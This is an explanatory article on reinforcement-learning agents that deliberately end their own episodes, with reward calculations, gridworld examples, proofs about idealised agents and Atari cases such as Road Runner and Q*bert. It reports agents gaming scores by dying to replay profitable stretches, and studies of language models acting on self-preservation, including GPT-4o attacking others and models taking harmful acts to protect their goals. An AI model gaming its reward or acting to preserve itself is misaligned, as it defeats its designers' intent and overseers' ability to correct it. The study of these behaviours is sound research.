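# Reinforcement learning agents that deliberately end their own episodes

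## What does it mean for an agent to end its own episode?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a video game or a simulated body. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and training gradually shifts it towards actions that bring more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses some for breaking it. Training is usually divided into short runs called episodes. Self-termination means that a trained agent reliably chooses an action that ends its episode when it could have continued. Some agents walk into lava, topple over or leave the level, although designers tend to expect an agent to put off failure for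 as long as it can.

### A walker in a corridor

In a simple example, a walker moves along a corridor of seven squares in a row. The leftmost square is a pit and the rightmost is a goal. The walker starts on the square beside the pit, five steps from the goal, and on each turn it can step left, step right or stand still. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and nothing else changes the score.

The walker's policy is the rule that picks its action on each square. A table with one row per square would be enough for a world this small, but agents in video games meet far too many situations for a table, so they usually use a neural network instead. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy as a map from each state to a probability for every action. Before training, the probabilities are roughly even, so the walker moves more or less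 at random. Training raises the probability of actions that tended to come before a reward.

An episode begins beside the pit and ends at the pit or the goal. Both squares are terminal states, so once the walker reaches either, the environment resets and no later reward counts towards that episode. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software library for building such environments, gives the usual formal treatment. Ending an episode amounts to entering a state that the agent never leaves and in which every reward is 0. In this treatment, the pit and the goal differ only in the 10 points the walker receives for entering the goal, and neither is marked as a death or a success.

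The quantity that training tries to increase is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counted for less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.9. A walker that goes straight to the goal receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and then 10, so its return is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. If it first stands still for two turns, the same 10 points arrive later and the return drops to about 5.31.

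Value is the return an agent can expect from a given state onward. It depends on the policy as well as the state. Under the policy that walks straight to the goal, the starting square has a value of 6.56 and the next square 7.29, because the reward is one step closer. Under a policy that always steps left, the starting square has a value of 0. If a policy tosses a coin on the first turn to choose between the pit and the direct route, the starting square's value is the average of 0 and 6.56, which is 3.28. With these rewards the pit is a poor choice, but other rewards can make it the best square in the corridor.

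### Four kinds of ending

Many Atari games, the standard test bed for game-playing agents, give the player several lives. Montezuma's Revenge gives five. Losing one sends the character back a little way, but the player can still score points. The experimenter decides whether losing a life also ends the episode. The deep Q-network, the 2015 program that first played a large share of these games at human level, trained with episodes that ended at every lost life, but its evaluation ran over whole games. *Dopamine* (2018), which documents a research framework for such experiments, reports that ending episodes this way helps in some of the simpler games. It also cites earlier evidence that this hurts in others, because the agent cannot learn what happens after it loses a life. Machado and colleagues recommended dropping the practice. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) defended the extra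 signal as reasonable because it is hard to imagine a game in which the best policy loses a life. Some agents have since died in order to replay a profitable level, which weakens that argument.

Game over occurs when the player has finished the game or run out of lives, which is where a human would normally stop. It is a fully terminal state because the player cannot score any more points until the game is reset.

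Experimenters also end episodes at a time limit. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced the Atari benchmark, an episode ended at game over or after five minutes of play, whichever came first. Towers and colleagues call a time-limit stop truncation and reserve termination for endings that depend on the state the agent has reached. The learning algorithm sets the value of everything after a termination to 0, but after a truncation it estimates what the agent would have gone on to earn. In their example of a car race, if the finish line terminates the episode, a car may cross it already heading for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If the line truncates the episode instead, training favours driving as though the race went on.

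Pardo and colleagues produced both effects in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent observed the remaining time and faced a time limit that ended the task. It learned to dive forward in its last moments to gain a little distance, which they call a "photo finish". Another agent trained in runs of only 200 steps, with an algorithm that treated the limit as an interruption, and learned to hop for at least a million steps. The time limit was about to end the first agent's episode whatever the robot did, so the dive only resembles self-termination.

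Training also ends, but nothing inside an episode marks when. Each trial in the 2012 Atari protocol consisted of 5,000 training episodes followed by 500 evaluation episodes, in which the agent kept acting but its policy no longer changed. Ordinarily, no action inside the game ends training, and no reward depends on training ending. A walker that steps into the pit ends only the current episode, and the environment then puts it back beside the pit for the next one.

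### When an ending is deliberate

A walker that falls into a pit may simply be bad at walking. The fall counts as deliberate only if the walker could have avoided it and falls regularly. If the floor slopes so steeply that every action leads into the pit, the walker has no alternative. Agents also try random actions during training, so one stray step to the left is an accident. But if a trained walker steps left into the pit in nine episodes out of ten, with open corridor to its right, random exploration and the slope of the floor don't explain the falls.

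An agent can also end its episodes consistently through incompetence. A simulated biped that has never learned to balance falls every time. The most informative check is therefore to lower the reward for the ending, train a new agent with everything else unchanged, and see whether the behaviour fades. Retraining is necessary because a policy that no longer learns does not respond to a change in the reward. However, falls could also become rarer because a penalty for falling gives a clumsy agent a stronger signal for learning to balance. It is safer to infer that the first agent ended its episodes deliberately if it has already shown, in other episodes or at other moments, that it can avoid the ending.

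A case from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of the game Minecraft, fits the pattern. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) found that an agent with 17 available actions ended 69.0% of 10,000 episodes in lava, and that a second agent, trained with a 2-point penalty for dying, did not behave this way. They describe the first agent's behaviour in the language of depression and suicide, but by a "depressed" state they mean one whose predicted value is below zero. "Deliberate" likewise describes how a policy's actions depend on the alternatives and the rewards, and implies no feeling or awareness.

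It also does not imply that the agent understood what its designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues discuss agents from a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack that stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of working towards the game's real goal. According to the researchers, these agents did not know that the behaviour was unwanted and were only maximising the feedback they received.

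### Agents that avoid ending, and three readings of them

The opposite behaviour, avoiding the end of an episode, has drawn more attention. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013), written for a joke conference, describes a real program that the computer scientist Tom Murphy built to play Nintendo games. Rather than being trained on a reward, the program took a short recording of a human playing, looked for numbers in the game's memory that tended to go up, and treated their rise as progress. It then tried out possible futures in a simulated console and committed to the most promising next ten frames. In Tetris it completed no lines, and just before the piece that would have lost the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Murphy commented that "the only winning move is not to play", but he did not attribute a wish to survive to the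 program. In Bubble Bobble it at first threw lives away, apparently because dying was a quick way to move the character to a corner, and it played carefully only on its last life.

Other observers do attribute motives to agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), lay participants watched a game-playing agent and then described its method. One called it paranoid about extending its life. In another description, it assigned a positive number of points to its own destruction. The researchers deducted marks from answers that said it was trying to preserve its health. Professionals use similar words about language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, that act as agents. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed such models in a simulated world with scarce resources. GPT-4o attacked others in 83.3% of cases under the default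 instructions and in 16.7% after the researchers added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a game. The paper interprets the difference as a hint that the aggression reflected genuine survival instincts. But a model that simply changes its behaviour when its instructions change would produce the same figures.

These descriptions can mean at least three different things. One is that the agent has a survival drive, a tendency to keep going regardless of the reward for continuing. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), another study of language models, uses a similar idea in its instructions for grading the models' reasoning, which define a self-preservation instinct as "a core drive to prioritize the model's own continued existence". A walker with such a drive would stay out of the pit even if it lost points on every turn it spent elsewhere in the corridor and got none for reaching the goal.

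Avoiding the end of the episode could also be an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps achieve another. The walker cannot collect its 10 points from the bottom of a pit, so it has a reason to stay out. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, explains resistance to shutdown this way and denies that it comes from survival instincts. The argument does not require any particular goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a result of Turner and colleagues that most reward functions, including arbitrary ones, give an optimal Pac-Man agent an incentive to stay alive. In public discussion, people can easily confuse an instrumental goal with a survival drive. Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say* (2025) refers to a drive in its headline, but a quotation in the item calls surviving "an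 important instrumental step for many different goals".

On the most modest reading, the agent has learned to avoid low-value states. During training, nothing follows a fall into the pit, so the estimated value of stepping left settles at 0 while the estimate for stepping right rises towards 6.56, and the policy comes to favour stepping right. This requires no concept of continuing and no reasoning from survival to the goal. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of this for idealised agents that maximise value. They define death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions, and show that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent can therefore handle death effectively without explicitly representing it. Whether it avoids or seeks death depends on whether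 the other rewards are above or below 0. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an even plainer case, in which agents earned reward only for meeting the unexpected and had no signal that an episode had ended. For them, dying was just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

The instrumental and low-value readings predict the same behavior in a familiar corridor, since both make avoidance depend on what lies ahead, but they predict different behavior when the danger is new. Suppose someone installs a trapdoor of a kind the walker never met in training. A walker that works out the consequences of its steps, and knows what trapdoors do, would go round it to protect its chance of reaching the goal. One that has only learned which squares are worth little may well step on it, because it hasn't learned a low value for that square. Few experiments on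 current systems make such a comparison. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation in language models, one of which put 16 models into acute crises where a harmful act was the only way left to protect the model's goal. The review concluded that, because both studies relied on such glaring situations, their results cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenarios themselves.

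## When does ending the episode earn the most reward?

An agent that maximises its return ends the episode when ending pays more than the best way of carrying on. Suppose that in some state the agent can take an action that ends the episode and pays E, or choose among several actions that do not end it. Each of those other actions brings a reward R at once and leads to a next state with value V, so it is worth R + γV. If chance affects the outcome, its worth is the average over the possible outcomes. Call the largest of these figures C, the best value of continuing. The agent does better to end the episode when

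E > C

and does equally well either way when the two are equal. E needs no term for what comes afterwards, because no reward counts after a terminal state.

The value V comes from making the same comparison in every later state and always choosing the best action, so C already includes the option of ending the episode later. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, calls this recursive definition of V the Bellman equation.

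If ending the episode gives a reward of 0, ending is the best choice whenever C, the highest expected return from continuing, is negative. If ending gives some other reward, it is the best choice when that reward is greater than C. For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of −0.01 on every step forever, whatever it does. Continuing is then worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent should end the episode if the penalty for ending is 0.5 and continue indefinitely if the penalty is 2. A penalty for dying therefore deters an agent only if it is larger than what the agent would lose by staying alive.

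### Adding a constant to every step

Designers often add a fixed amount to the reward for each step. A small negative amount encourages an agent to hurry, and a positive one, called a survival bonus, is meant to keep it going. Write b for the amount and T for the number of steps in the episode. The first step contributes b, the second γb, the third γ²b, and so on up to the last, so the return changes by

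b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting (γ = 1) the change is simply bT.

Adding the same constant b to the reward at every step changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on the episode's length. With γ = 0.9, a one-step episode gains b, a five-step episode gains about 4.1b and an endless one gains 10b. A positive b therefore favours policies with long episodes, and a negative b favours those with short ones. If b is large enough, it can reverse the ranking of two policies.

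Adding a constant b to every reward in a task that never ends raises every policy's return by b/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Nor does it change if all episodes have the same fixed length. The ranking can change only when the agent's choices affect episode length, because the terminal state still gives a reward of 0 after the designers have shifted every other reward. They could correct for this by adding a further bγ/(1 − γ) to the reward for ending, which is the discounted total of the constants the agent would have received by continuing forever. Every episode would then gain b/(1 − γ), whatever its length. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number needs no correction, because it multiplies every return by that number.

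### The corridor with a reward for each step

A version of the seven-square corridor shows where the ranking changes. The walker again starts one step from the pit and five steps from the goal. This time, reaching the goal earns 1 point and reaching the pit earns 0. Every step, including the last, also adds a reward r. Later rewards count in full, and the episode stops after 100 steps if the walker has reached neither end.

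Walking into the pit takes one step and returns r. Going straight to the goal takes five steps and returns 1 + 5r. The pit is better when r > 1 + 5r, which simplifies to r < −0.25. Reaching the goal adds 1 point but takes four more steps, so the goal is better only when each extra step loses less than a quarter of a point.

When the reward per step, r, is between −0.25 and 0, the walker does best to go straight to the goal, because each extra step lowers the return. When r is 0, the arrival time doesn't affect the return. When r is above 0, each step adds to the return, so the walker does best to wait and step onto the goal on the hundredth step, for a return of 1 + 100r.

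| Per-step reward | Pit at once | Straight to the goal | Goal on step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | **−0.5** | −1.5 | −49 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | **0.5** | −9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | **11** |

To arrive on the last possible step, a policy must take account of the time. A policy that depends only on the walker's square, and always picks the same action in a given square, either goes straight to the goal or never reaches it. For such a policy, staying in the corridor until the limit earns more than going to the goal once 100r exceeds 1 + 5r, which happens at a per-step reward of about 0.011. With a survival bonus of 0.02, the walker would never finish, because it earns 2 points by staying and 1.1 by going to the goal.

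The best ending also depends on the starting square. If the walker starts one square further to the right, the pit is two steps away and the goal is four, so entering the pit earns more reward only if r is below −0.5. From the middle square, both ends are three steps away, and reaching the goal earns more at any r. With r = −0.3, the walker does best by entering the pit from the original starting square but going to the goal from one square to the right. A policy that does this would pass the test for a deliberate ending, because the walker reliably reaches the goal when doing so earns more than entering the pit.

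A penalty for falling lowers the value of r at which the walker switches to the pit, but with a 1-point penalty it still takes the pit when r is below −0.5. Discounting makes the pit the better choice at smaller step penalties, because the goal's point arrives at the end of the walk and so shrinks more than the penalties for earlier steps. With no penalty for falling, the switch moves from −0.25 to about −0.21 at γ = 0.9 and to about −0.07 at γ = 0.5.

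### A grid with a harmful exit

Russell and Norvig's best-known example adds chance and an exit with a negative reward. The grid has four columns and three rows, with a wall in the second square of the middle row. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. The top-right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Every square other than the exits carries the same reward, and later rewards count in full.

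In the standard version, the reward for each step is −0.04, and the best policy is cautious. The agent goes up the left-hand side and along the top, and even from the third square of the bottom row it turns back and takes the long way round. If the penalty per step is between about 0.09 and 0.43, the agent instead takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the −1 exit on the way. If the penalty is large enough, it heads for the nearest exit, even one worth −1. From the starting corner, the −1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five.

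The third edition of the textbook gives the threshold for this last change as −1.6284, but solving the grid's equations gives a slightly lower figure, about −1.65. The threshold depends on the agent's choice in the square to the left of the −1 exit. From there, an agent that heads for +1 takes an average of 2.33 steps, including slips, and collects an average of 0.75 at the exit. An agent that heads for −1 takes an average of 1.40 steps and collects an average of −0.78. Heading for +1 therefore earns 1.53 more at the exit but takes 0.93 more steps, so the two choices earn the same total when the reward per step is about −1.65. The corridor calculation likewise divides the extra reward by the extra steps.

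In other squares, the best move changes at much smaller step penalties. In the bottom-right corner, the −1 exit is one move away and the +1 exit is four, and an agent there does best to walk into −1 once the penalty per step exceeds about 0.45. In the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) maps the best move from every square for five ranges of the step reward. For the harshest range, the map shows an agent beside the −1 exit turning away towards +1 because that is better on average, but this is right only until the penalty exceeds 1.65.

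When the step cost is below about 0.02, the agent avoids any risk of entering the −1 exit. Beside that exit, it moves directly away, into the wall, and keeps bumping into it until a slip carries the agent up or down. With a positive step reward, it avoids both exits, including the one worth +1. Gao notes that any move is then acceptable in most squares, and the choice matters only in the three squares next to an exit. The agent's total reward is infinite because the grid has no time limit and no discounting. Discounting would change this result for small rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.005 per step is worth only 0.5 over an endless stay, so an agent next to the +1 exit would do better to leave.

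These policies are all optimal, but an agent in training may be far from optimal. In *MDP*, a worked version of the grid with code, Hahsler simulated a fixed policy whose move for each square was chosen at random. The agent failed to reach an exit within 100 moves in all 1,000 runs, and it earned −4 each time. The best policy earns about 0.75 from the same corner with the same penalty per move. Walking to the −1 exit would earn about −1.1 if no move slipped, which is worse than 0.75 but much better than −4. An agent in training estimates the value of continuing largely from its current behavior, so it can learn to take a harmful exit because it plays badly, even when a more skilled policy would have reason to go on.

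### A proof for an idealised agent

The corridor and the grid are small enough to solve square by square. Martin and colleagues proved a more general result for AIμ, an idealised agent that can be placed in any environment, knows exactly how that environment responds, and always takes the highest-value action.

On each turn AIμ acts and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Given everything that has happened so far and the action just taken, each possible percept has some probability. Ordinarily these probabilities add up to 1. In this framework they may add up to less, and the shortfall is the probability that the agent dies:

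L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible percepts)

If an action leads to one percept with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.3, and no others, the agent has a 0.2 chance of receiving no percept and dying. It cannot act again without a percept, because its policy only covers histories that end in a percept.

The proofs use the fact that an action leading to certain death has value 0. An action's value is a sum over the possible percepts, with each percept's reward and the value of what follows weighted by that percept's probability. If death is certain, L = 1 and every percept has probability 0, so the sum is 0 whatever the rewards are.

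Suppose first that rewards are never negative, so no action can have a value below 0. Martin and colleagues also assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting choice to make. That action's value must be positive, and therefore higher than the value of certain death, which is 0. AIμ therefore never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately.

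If every reward is negative, any action that leaves some chance of survival has a value below 0, because the agent might receive a negative reward and can never receive a positive one to offset it. Certain death has a value of 0, so AIμ takes an action that brings it whenever one is available. The proof needs rewards strictly below 0, because an agent that could receive a reward of exactly 0 forever would do as well by surviving as by dying.

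An experimenter can turn one case into the other by subtracting 1 from every reward (adding a constant b = −1), which changes a range of 0 to 1 into a range of −1 to 0. Death keeps its value of 0 while the value of everything else falls, so death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best. In an environment without death, the same subtraction would leave AIμ's behaviour unchanged. Martin and colleagues write that the reward range in a sense sets the strength of the agent's "self-preservation drive". Since subtracting a constant can reverse this drive, it depends entirely on the rewards for continuing and is not a survival drive in the stricter sense.

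They tentatively suggest a use for the result. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it could, and this might stop it from improving itself to a dangerous level. They concede that such an agent would pose its own risk and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

The theorems named "Self-preserving AIμ" and "Suicidal AIμ" cover only death that is certain and immediate. An agent with only positive rewards may still risk death. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.1 on every step, and a risky one gives 1 but has a one-in-five chance each time of killing the agent before it receives that step's reward. With γ = 0.9, always taking the safe action has an expected discounted return of 1, and always taking the risky one has a return of about 2.9. The agent therefore takes the risk, although it would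 never choose certain death. The theorems also leave out environments that mix positive and negative rewards, as most games do. There the agent has to compare E with C in each situation.

Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently from the idealised ones in their paper, which no computer could run. Unlike AIμ, which never has to learn anything, a trained agent has to estimate values from limited experience and may get them wrong.

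They also examine AIXI, a related idealised agent that does have to learn about its environment, and find that its experience misleads it about death. AIXI can observe that it has survived but never that it has died. If it starts out considering a safe world and a world with a 10% chance of death on every step equally likely, then after surviving 20 steps it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 11%, even if it is in that world. Over time, its estimate of the danger on the path it is following falls to 0. The estimate need not fall for actions it has never tried, so an AIXI that has always kept away from a cliff can still treat jumping off as fatal. Game-playing agents, by contrast, can experience thousands of endings in training and learn what each one was worth.

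### Three routes to self-termination

An agent can earn more reward by ending an episode than by continuing it when it avoids further penalties, has little reward left to collect, or restarts in a state where it can earn more. The corridor can illustrate all three cases.

When the reward for each step is r = −0.3, a walker can avoid further penalties by stepping into the pit. The pit gives no reward, but every other course of action leads to a lower total. The agent's behaviour changes if designers reduce the step penalty far enough or make the goal valuable enough to justify the walk. Trained agents have ended episodes to avoid penalties in games and in simulated locomotion.

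Ending the episode can also earn the most reward when there is little left to gain, even if the agent receives no penalty for each step. If r is 0, the pit gives a reward of 0.1 and the goal's reward is reduced to 0.05, the walker does best by entering the pit, and the designers have no step penalty to remove. Similarly, a game-playing agent that has collected most of the points within reach may do best by exiting if the exit gives a small bonus. If neither the exit nor anything else gives a reward, ending and continuing are both worth 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. A very small penalty or bonus is then enough to determine what it does.

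Restarting is worthwhile only if the return includes rewards from after the restart. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) describes tasks in which the agent may control when the environment resets and all rewards after a reset still count. A game in which the character loses a life and plays on works in much the same way. Such a reset ends a life or an attempt, but the agent's run continues. If V₀ is the value of the state where the agent restarts, a reset is worth E + γV₀, which can exceed C even when the reset itself gives no reward or carries a penalty.

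The corridor illustrates this if a coin worth 1 point sits on the square to the right of the start and reappears whenever the walker falls into the pit and returns to its starting square. Steps carry no penalty, the run lasts 100 steps, and reaching the goal, still worth 1 point, ends the run. The walker can take the coin and then take two steps back into the pit, which uses three steps per coin. Over 100 steps it collects 34 points. If the first fall ended the run instead, the walker would do best to pick up a single coin on the way to the goal, for a total of 2 points.

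## Why have game agents died in order to replay or restart?

In the corridor with the reappearing coin, falling into the pit increases the walker's return because coins collected afterwards still count towards it. Researchers have reported agents that gain from dying in two Atari games, Road Runner and Q*bert. Others have predicted that agents would deliberately reach game over to replay the opening of a game, but they did not train any to test this. A language model has also lost battles on purpose in a Pokémon game, but it did so because of a mistaken belief and earned no reward for it.

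### A well-timed death in Road Runner

In Road Runner, a side-scrolling Atari game, a coyote chases the player's character along a road. The Farama Foundation, which documents the standard software for Atari experiments, says the agent's rewards are the game's points. The player earns points by eating seeds and steel shot on the road and by destroying the coyote.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to die at a precise moment on Level 1. Dying makes the agent repeat part of the level, where it earns more points than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Deaths on Level 1 are easy to avoid, because the main danger is touching the coyote and the character can run away. The agent must also survive until the profitable moment, so clumsiness is a poor explanation for its death.

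Saunders and colleagues treat the exploit as already known, citing *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). An appendix to that paper sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore. It lists Road Runner and seven other games under "score exploit", meaning that an agent with only simple random exploration finds a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. Bellemare and colleagues do not say what the Road Runner exploit is or mention dying in connection with it. The account of the timed death therefore rests on Saunders and colleagues, who give no scores for it and do not say how many agents learned it.

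The two papers also disagree about how well the exploit scores. Bellemare and colleagues write that score exploits lead to behaviour that is optimal by the benchmark's measure, though uninteresting to humans. Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner exploit a local optimum that would never trap a human player, which implies that a very different policy would score more. Their judgement probably deserves more weight here because it is about Road Runner specifically, while Bellemare and colleagues are describing a whole group of games.

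### Did points after the death count?

The explanation holds only if points earned after the death count towards the agent's return. They do not count if losing a life ends the training episode, as it did for the original deep Q-network.

For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues trained a version of the deep Q-network, and their list of its settings includes ending the episode when the agent loses a life. For Road Runner they used A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of value, and their list of its settings has no such entry. They never state outright that the return in Road Runner included points earned after a death. But when they tested a penalty for dying on Level 1, they made it larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so that no reward after the death could make up for it. This would have been unnecessary if the return had stopped at the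 death, so later points very probably counted.

Whether a lost life ends the episode can greatly affect an agent's score. Bellemare and colleagues tested both settings on Montezuma's Revenge, using A3C agents trained with an added exploration bonus. In the version of the environment that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, the average score after 200 million frames was about 143 when a lost life ended the episode and about 1,127 when it did not. The researchers comment that losing a life is very different from restarting an episode in most games. They did not report this comparison for Road Runner, where it would have tested the explanation directly.

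### When a replay pays

Suppose an agent has reached a point where it can either die or go on. After dying, it needs k steps to get back to that point, including any pause while the game restarts, and it collects P points on the way. By going on, it would collect an average of g points per step, or gk over the same k steps. Dying pays when P is greater than gk, which is the same as

P/k > g

The left-hand side is the number of points the replay earns per step. The rule applies when the agent has a spare life and enough time to complete the replay, and when rewards earned after the death still count toward its return.

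Suppose the last stretch of Level 1 takes 80 steps and earns 500 points, and the game takes another 20 steps to restart after a death. Each replay then earns 5 points per step. If a beginner earns 3 points per step on Level 2 and has 1,000 steps and plenty of lives left, it would earn 5,000 points from ten replays but only 3,000 by going on. A more skilled agent that earned 8 points per step on Level 2 would earn 8,000 by going on, so it would do better to stay alive.

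An agent can replay the stretch only as many times as it has lives to spare. With three spare lives and the same 1,000 steps, the beginner can replay it three times for 1,500 points, then spend 700 steps on Level 2 for another 2,100. The total of 3,600 is still more than it would earn by going on at once. However, if the agent has no time limit and plays until its lives run out, points per life matter more than points per step. A beginner who lasts 250 steps on Level 2, and restarts there after each death, earns 750 points per life. Using one of those lives for a 500-point replay loses 250 points, even though the replay earns points faster.

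Discounting makes replaying slightly less attractive, because the pause comes before the points. The Road Runner agents in *Trial without Error* had a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor, if the 500 points are spread evenly over the 80 steps, replaying forever is worth about as much as a steady 4.5 points per step. An agent that earns 4.7 points per step on Level 2 should therefore keep playing, whereas without discounting it should die and replay.

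In the same example, an agent can get stuck. Some practice on Level 2 might raise the beginner's rate from 3 points per step to 4, but replaying still earns more, so training still favours dying. An agent that keeps dying on Level 1 also gets little practice on Level 2, and may never become good enough there to earn more by going on than by replaying. A human player who expects to improve can accept a few low-scoring games, but the training algorithm has only the rewards that the agent has collected so far to learn from.

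### A shared fall in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player's character jumps between platforms while enemies pursue it. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents for this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that does not estimate the value of any state. In each round, the algorithm made 798 copies of a neural network, changed each slightly at random and had it play one game. It ranked the copies only by their total score for the game, averaged the changes in the top 50, giving the best ones more weight, and began the next round from the result.

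An episode covered several lives and could last up to 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they let episodes continue past the first death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Points scored after a death in Q*bert therefore counted.

In one observed solution, the agent gathered some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed, and both died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it kept repeating the cycle.

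A reset is worth E + γV₀. The Road Runner agent gains from V₀ because it restarts in a high-scoring part of the level, whereas the Q*bert agent gains from E because the fall itself earns points. The Q*bert agent also gets its life back. The replay rule still applies if P is the points for one enemy and k is the steps needed to lure the next. As long as each fall earns a new life, only the time limit stops the cycle. If losing a life ended the episode, the extra life would be worthless and the agent could gain from at most one such fall.

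Chrabaszcz and colleagues identified the cycle by watching the agents play. They did not remove the points for the enemy and retrain, which would have been a better test. Still, the agent jumped when the enemy was close enough to follow, and random stumbling would not produce that timing so regularly. By contrast, their agents in Seaquest, a submarine game, dived to the bottom and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something, but did not respond to running out of oxygen and soon died. Nothing in the description suggests that these deaths earned anything, so incompetence is enough to explain them.

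It is harder to tell whether the Q*bert agent could have done better by playing on, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which score belongs to the agent that kept falling. The three main training runs ended with average scores of about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100. The highest average almost certainly comes from a bug in the game rather than from falling. The bug gave one agent close to a million points in 8 of its 30 test games.

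### A warning about endless restarts

After game over, the character returns to the beginning, and most training methods stop counting reward. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues gave their agents a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. In preliminary experiments with no other reward, the agents explored better when training also counted the rewards that came after game over.

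Burda and colleagues explain this with an imaginary player, Alice, who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If her return stops at game over, failure means losing everything she might still have discovered, and she may become too cautious. In practice, failure only means that she has to replay the opening, which she already knows and presumably finds less interesting.

They warn against treating the game's own points in the same way. An agent could find a reward near the start, deliberately reach game over, restart and collect the reward again, in an endless cycle. The replay rule covers this case too, but k must include the time to lose every remaining life. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reward of 100 points lies 40 steps from the start and that reaching game over from there takes 60 steps. The cycle then earns 1 point per step, so an agent that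 averages less than that in the rest of the game would earn more by restarting repeatedly.

Curiosity does not create the same incentive for long, because the reward for seeing the opening screens shrinks as they become familiar, while the points available there stay the same on every replay. Burda and colleagues therefore trained each agent with the sum of two value estimates, one for curiosity that continued past game over and one for points that stopped there. In Montezuma's Revenge, these agents found more rooms than agents whose estimates both stopped at game over, with a similar average score.

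The endless restarts remain a prediction. In the experiments that combined curiosity with points, an action's return never included points earned after game over, so no agent could gain from dying to collect the same points again. Restarting can be the best policy mathematically, but an agent would still have to discover it by chance during training. It would need to reach game over soon enough after the first reward for the next round's reward to carry much weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, which Burda and colleagues used in these experiments, a reward 300 steps away counts for only about 5% of its full amount.

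### Lost battles in Pokémon

In the role-playing game Pokémon Red, a player whose entire team faints "blacks out" and returns to the last Pokémon Center they visited, or to their home town if they have not visited one. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the early part of this game. Episodes ended only after a set number of steps, so rewards earned after a blackout still counted. Their standard agent blacked out about nine times per episode, compared with about twice for skilled human players.

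These agents could carry reward across a loss, but they had little to gain from doing so. Map squares earned a reward only on the first visit in an episode, and most of the other reward came from completing events and raising the team's levels, so walking the same ground again earned almost nothing. Pleines and colleagues do not describe the blackouts as deliberate, and one of their comparisons suggests that they were not. When they removed a reward for healing, the agents stopped using Pokémon Centers, so a blackout sent them back to their home town. If the blackouts were deliberate, they should have become rarer once they set the agents back further, but the average number rose from 9.1 to 9.7. The comparison is imperfect because removing the healing reward may also have changed how the agents fought.

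In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, blacked out on purpose while playing Pokémon Red on a public video stream. Anthropic had not trained it to play the game. The model wrote out its reasoning before pressing buttons and kept notes in files it could consult later. The blogger justismills described what happened in a post titled *the blackout strategy*.

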